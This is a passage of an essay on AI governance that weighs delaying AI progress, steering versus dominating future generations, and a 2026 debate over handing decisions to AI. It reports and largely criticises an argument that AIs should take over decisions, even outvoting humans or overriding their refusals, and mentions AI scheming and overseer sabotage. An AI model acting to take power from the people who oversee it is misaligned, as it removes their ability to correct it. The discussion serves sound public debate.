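If the country waits until it knows which is true, it will go ahead only if the treatment is good. If the treatment is bad, it will do nothing and score zero. Before costs, waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

So waiting pays only if it costs less than 40.

Research seldom gives a certain answer. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether the treatment is good or bad, and the country follows that answer. Waiting is then worth 60*a* − 40(1 − *a*), or 100*a* − 40. If the research is right 80 per cent of the time, that comes to 40, and waiting is better than going ahead at once only if the loss from delay is less than 20. If the research is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is no better than going ahead at once, even if delay does no harm.

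Delay also harms people who die or suffer while it lasts. Suppose the treatment, if it is good, would also cure several fatal diseases, so that each year without it means a loss of 5. This loss counts only if the treatment is good, because otherwise the country would be right never to use it. The chance that it is good is 60 per cent, so the expected loss is 3 a year. If enforcing the delay adds another 1 a year, the total is 4, and waiting is worthwhile only if an answer that is certain to be right arrives within ten years. If the research is right only 80 per cent of the time, the limit is just under six years.

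These deaths count in the calculation like any other loss, but a woman who dies in the ninth year of the delay loses everything, and many of the people the delay protects have not been born. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still concludes that companies must improve AI more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

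A government that made this woman wait would owe her an effort to separate the cure from the irreversible change. If doctors could treat her without altering anyone's descendants, the argument for delay would not apply to her. She could also decide for herself whether to accept a risk that fell only on her.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the scores. A total utilitarian might give a world of blissful machines +100, while Panickssery would give it −100, and no experiment would settle who was right. Waiting would then help only if people could learn from moral argument as well as from research, as Ord hopes they can.

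So far, actual waiting periods have been much shorter than ten years. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model to improve later ones until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the delay could grow. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

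In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day pause hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would run through six more generations of models, so the pauses would total 84 days. Amodei calls the pause a first small step and an experiment. That is fair, but a two-week pause is worthwhile only if researchers can learn something important during it and are prepared to stop if the news is bad.

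### Steering and domination

People who try to protect their descendants have to steer the future to some extent, and steering can turn into domination, as Lewis feared. In Pettit's work, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life as they please, as a master can with a slave, even if they are kind and never do.

Patel compared shaping the future to raising children, which helps show where steering becomes domination. Suppose one mother teaches her son to value hard work. Another leaves her son's inheritance in a trust that pays out only while he works for the family firm, on terms the trustee can't change. Both want their sons to live by their values. The first son can later decide that his mother overvalued hard work and still keep whatever good her teaching did him. But if the second son decides to leave the firm, he loses his inheritance, even if he is entirely right about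 the firm.

A generation that built machines to enforce its values forever would be like the mother with the trust, however good its intentions, because the machines could keep interfering with people after that generation had died. A generation that left behind schools, arguments and laws that later people could repeal would be more like the other mother.

People can also fail their descendants by not trying to influence them. A father who taught his daughter no values, for fear of imposing his own, would leave her to learn them from advertisers and anyone else she encountered. Similarly, if nobody deliberately shaped the values of artificial minds, commercial pressure would shape them.

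The comparison with children is weaker for minds that people design. A designed mind may be able to resist its makers only as much as they allow, so the makers have a duty to leave it able to disagree. Parents also give up control gradually, over about twenty years, and can watch how a child uses each new freedom. Few parents still withhold those freedoms once the child is an adult.

### Handing decisions to AI

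In 2026 people in and around AI companies argued openly about whether humans should keep control at all. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that they should not, because AIs could eventually be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle decisions that come too fast for us. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote this personal essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation.

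This is mainly an argument about the outcome. The blogger imagines a world optimised for the correct moral values, a world run as a compromise among reasonable moral views, and an unguided world much like the present one. The blogger guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On this view, humans left in charge would probably produce the unguided world and lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. Only a guess supports these very large differences, and someone who thought that a free and fairly happy society had already achieved most of what matters would reject them.

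The blogger also sets conditions for handing most decisions to AIs. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they should have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. They should also be willing to keep revising their values, so that nothing gets locked in.

That last condition protects people less than it seems to, because AIs could stay open to changing their values for a million years while humans had no way to take back the power they had given up. Bentham's Bulldog calls representative democracy a kind of handoff too, since voters give power to politicians. But voters can remove politicians, so the comparison holds only if people could also remove the AIs.

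The blogger suggests that handoff could happen if AIs were given political rights and then outvoted humans by sheer numbers, much as each generation gives way to the next. If AIs have moral claims, they may well deserve rights. But whoever owned enough computers might be able to create a billion AI voters in an afternoon, and no human generation can produce adult voters that quickly. People also usually live alongside their successors for decades before they have to depend on them.

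The essay's position is hardest to accept in one of its own examples. Suppose people learned that they ought to create a gigantic population whose lives are barely worth living, an idea philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. The blogger thinks humans would probably refuse, and treats this as a reason to put AIs in charge. Anyone who thinks people should have a say in their own future will see it as a reason not to. The blogger replies that humans could keep the nearby part of space for themselves, and that the stakes for billions of times more beings outweigh the harm of leaving humans out.

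Teslo objects to both the process and the outcome. She says a man who builds AI at a large company casually told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option. She asks where most of humanity consented to this. She also thinks that people who were comfortable but had no say in where their civilisation was going would have lost much of what makes human life worth having. Pettit's point about the gentle master supports her, since even an AI that treated everyone well would leave them at its mercy.

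The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters also argue from outcomes, using self-driving cars as an example. Once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that people should keep control of the future, which is mainly a claim about the process.

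Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro in Newsweek, Amodei said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He therefore puts the process ahead of the outcome. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Amodei opposes handing government over to AI but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

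The distinction is useful, but an AI given enough tasks can end up governing. An AI that sets the budget of every hospital, rather than just one, is making health policy. Amodei's 2024 essay mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, which sounds much more like governing than driving does. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that the company supports a handover. But Amodei raised that economy only as one possibility, and said the rewards could derive from human values.

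Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models, is more cautious. It tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. This rule is meant to keep mistakes correctable, and it leaves open how much power AIs should have once people have good reason to trust them.

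Burnham's position has no such time limit. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and that elected governments should shape AI's future. He also wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to report risks and incidents, independent experts to check their work, and the public to have confidence that AI is a force for good. All but the last of these demands are about the process. Taken literally, "always" would be a kind of lock-in, binding later generations even if some AIs turned out to be persons with a claim to govern themselves. Burnham was presumably thinking of the next few years, for which the principle is much easier to defend.

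On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow". So this too is a rule about process, and it would allow people and machines to become very different from today's, provided the machines did not get too far ahead of the people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that can always rise restrains a company only if someone else decides when to raise it.

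Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks the industry has largely accepted that machines will take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, many of them are making a forecast and have not yet judged the process or the outcome.

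Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI leaders have no better plan than a handover, though they know that people do not want one. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last. The only other option he knows of that would be less bad is not building superintelligent AI in the first place. That would mean waiting much longer than 14 days, and people who favour it would have to count those who died in the meantime of diseases that such an AI might have cured.
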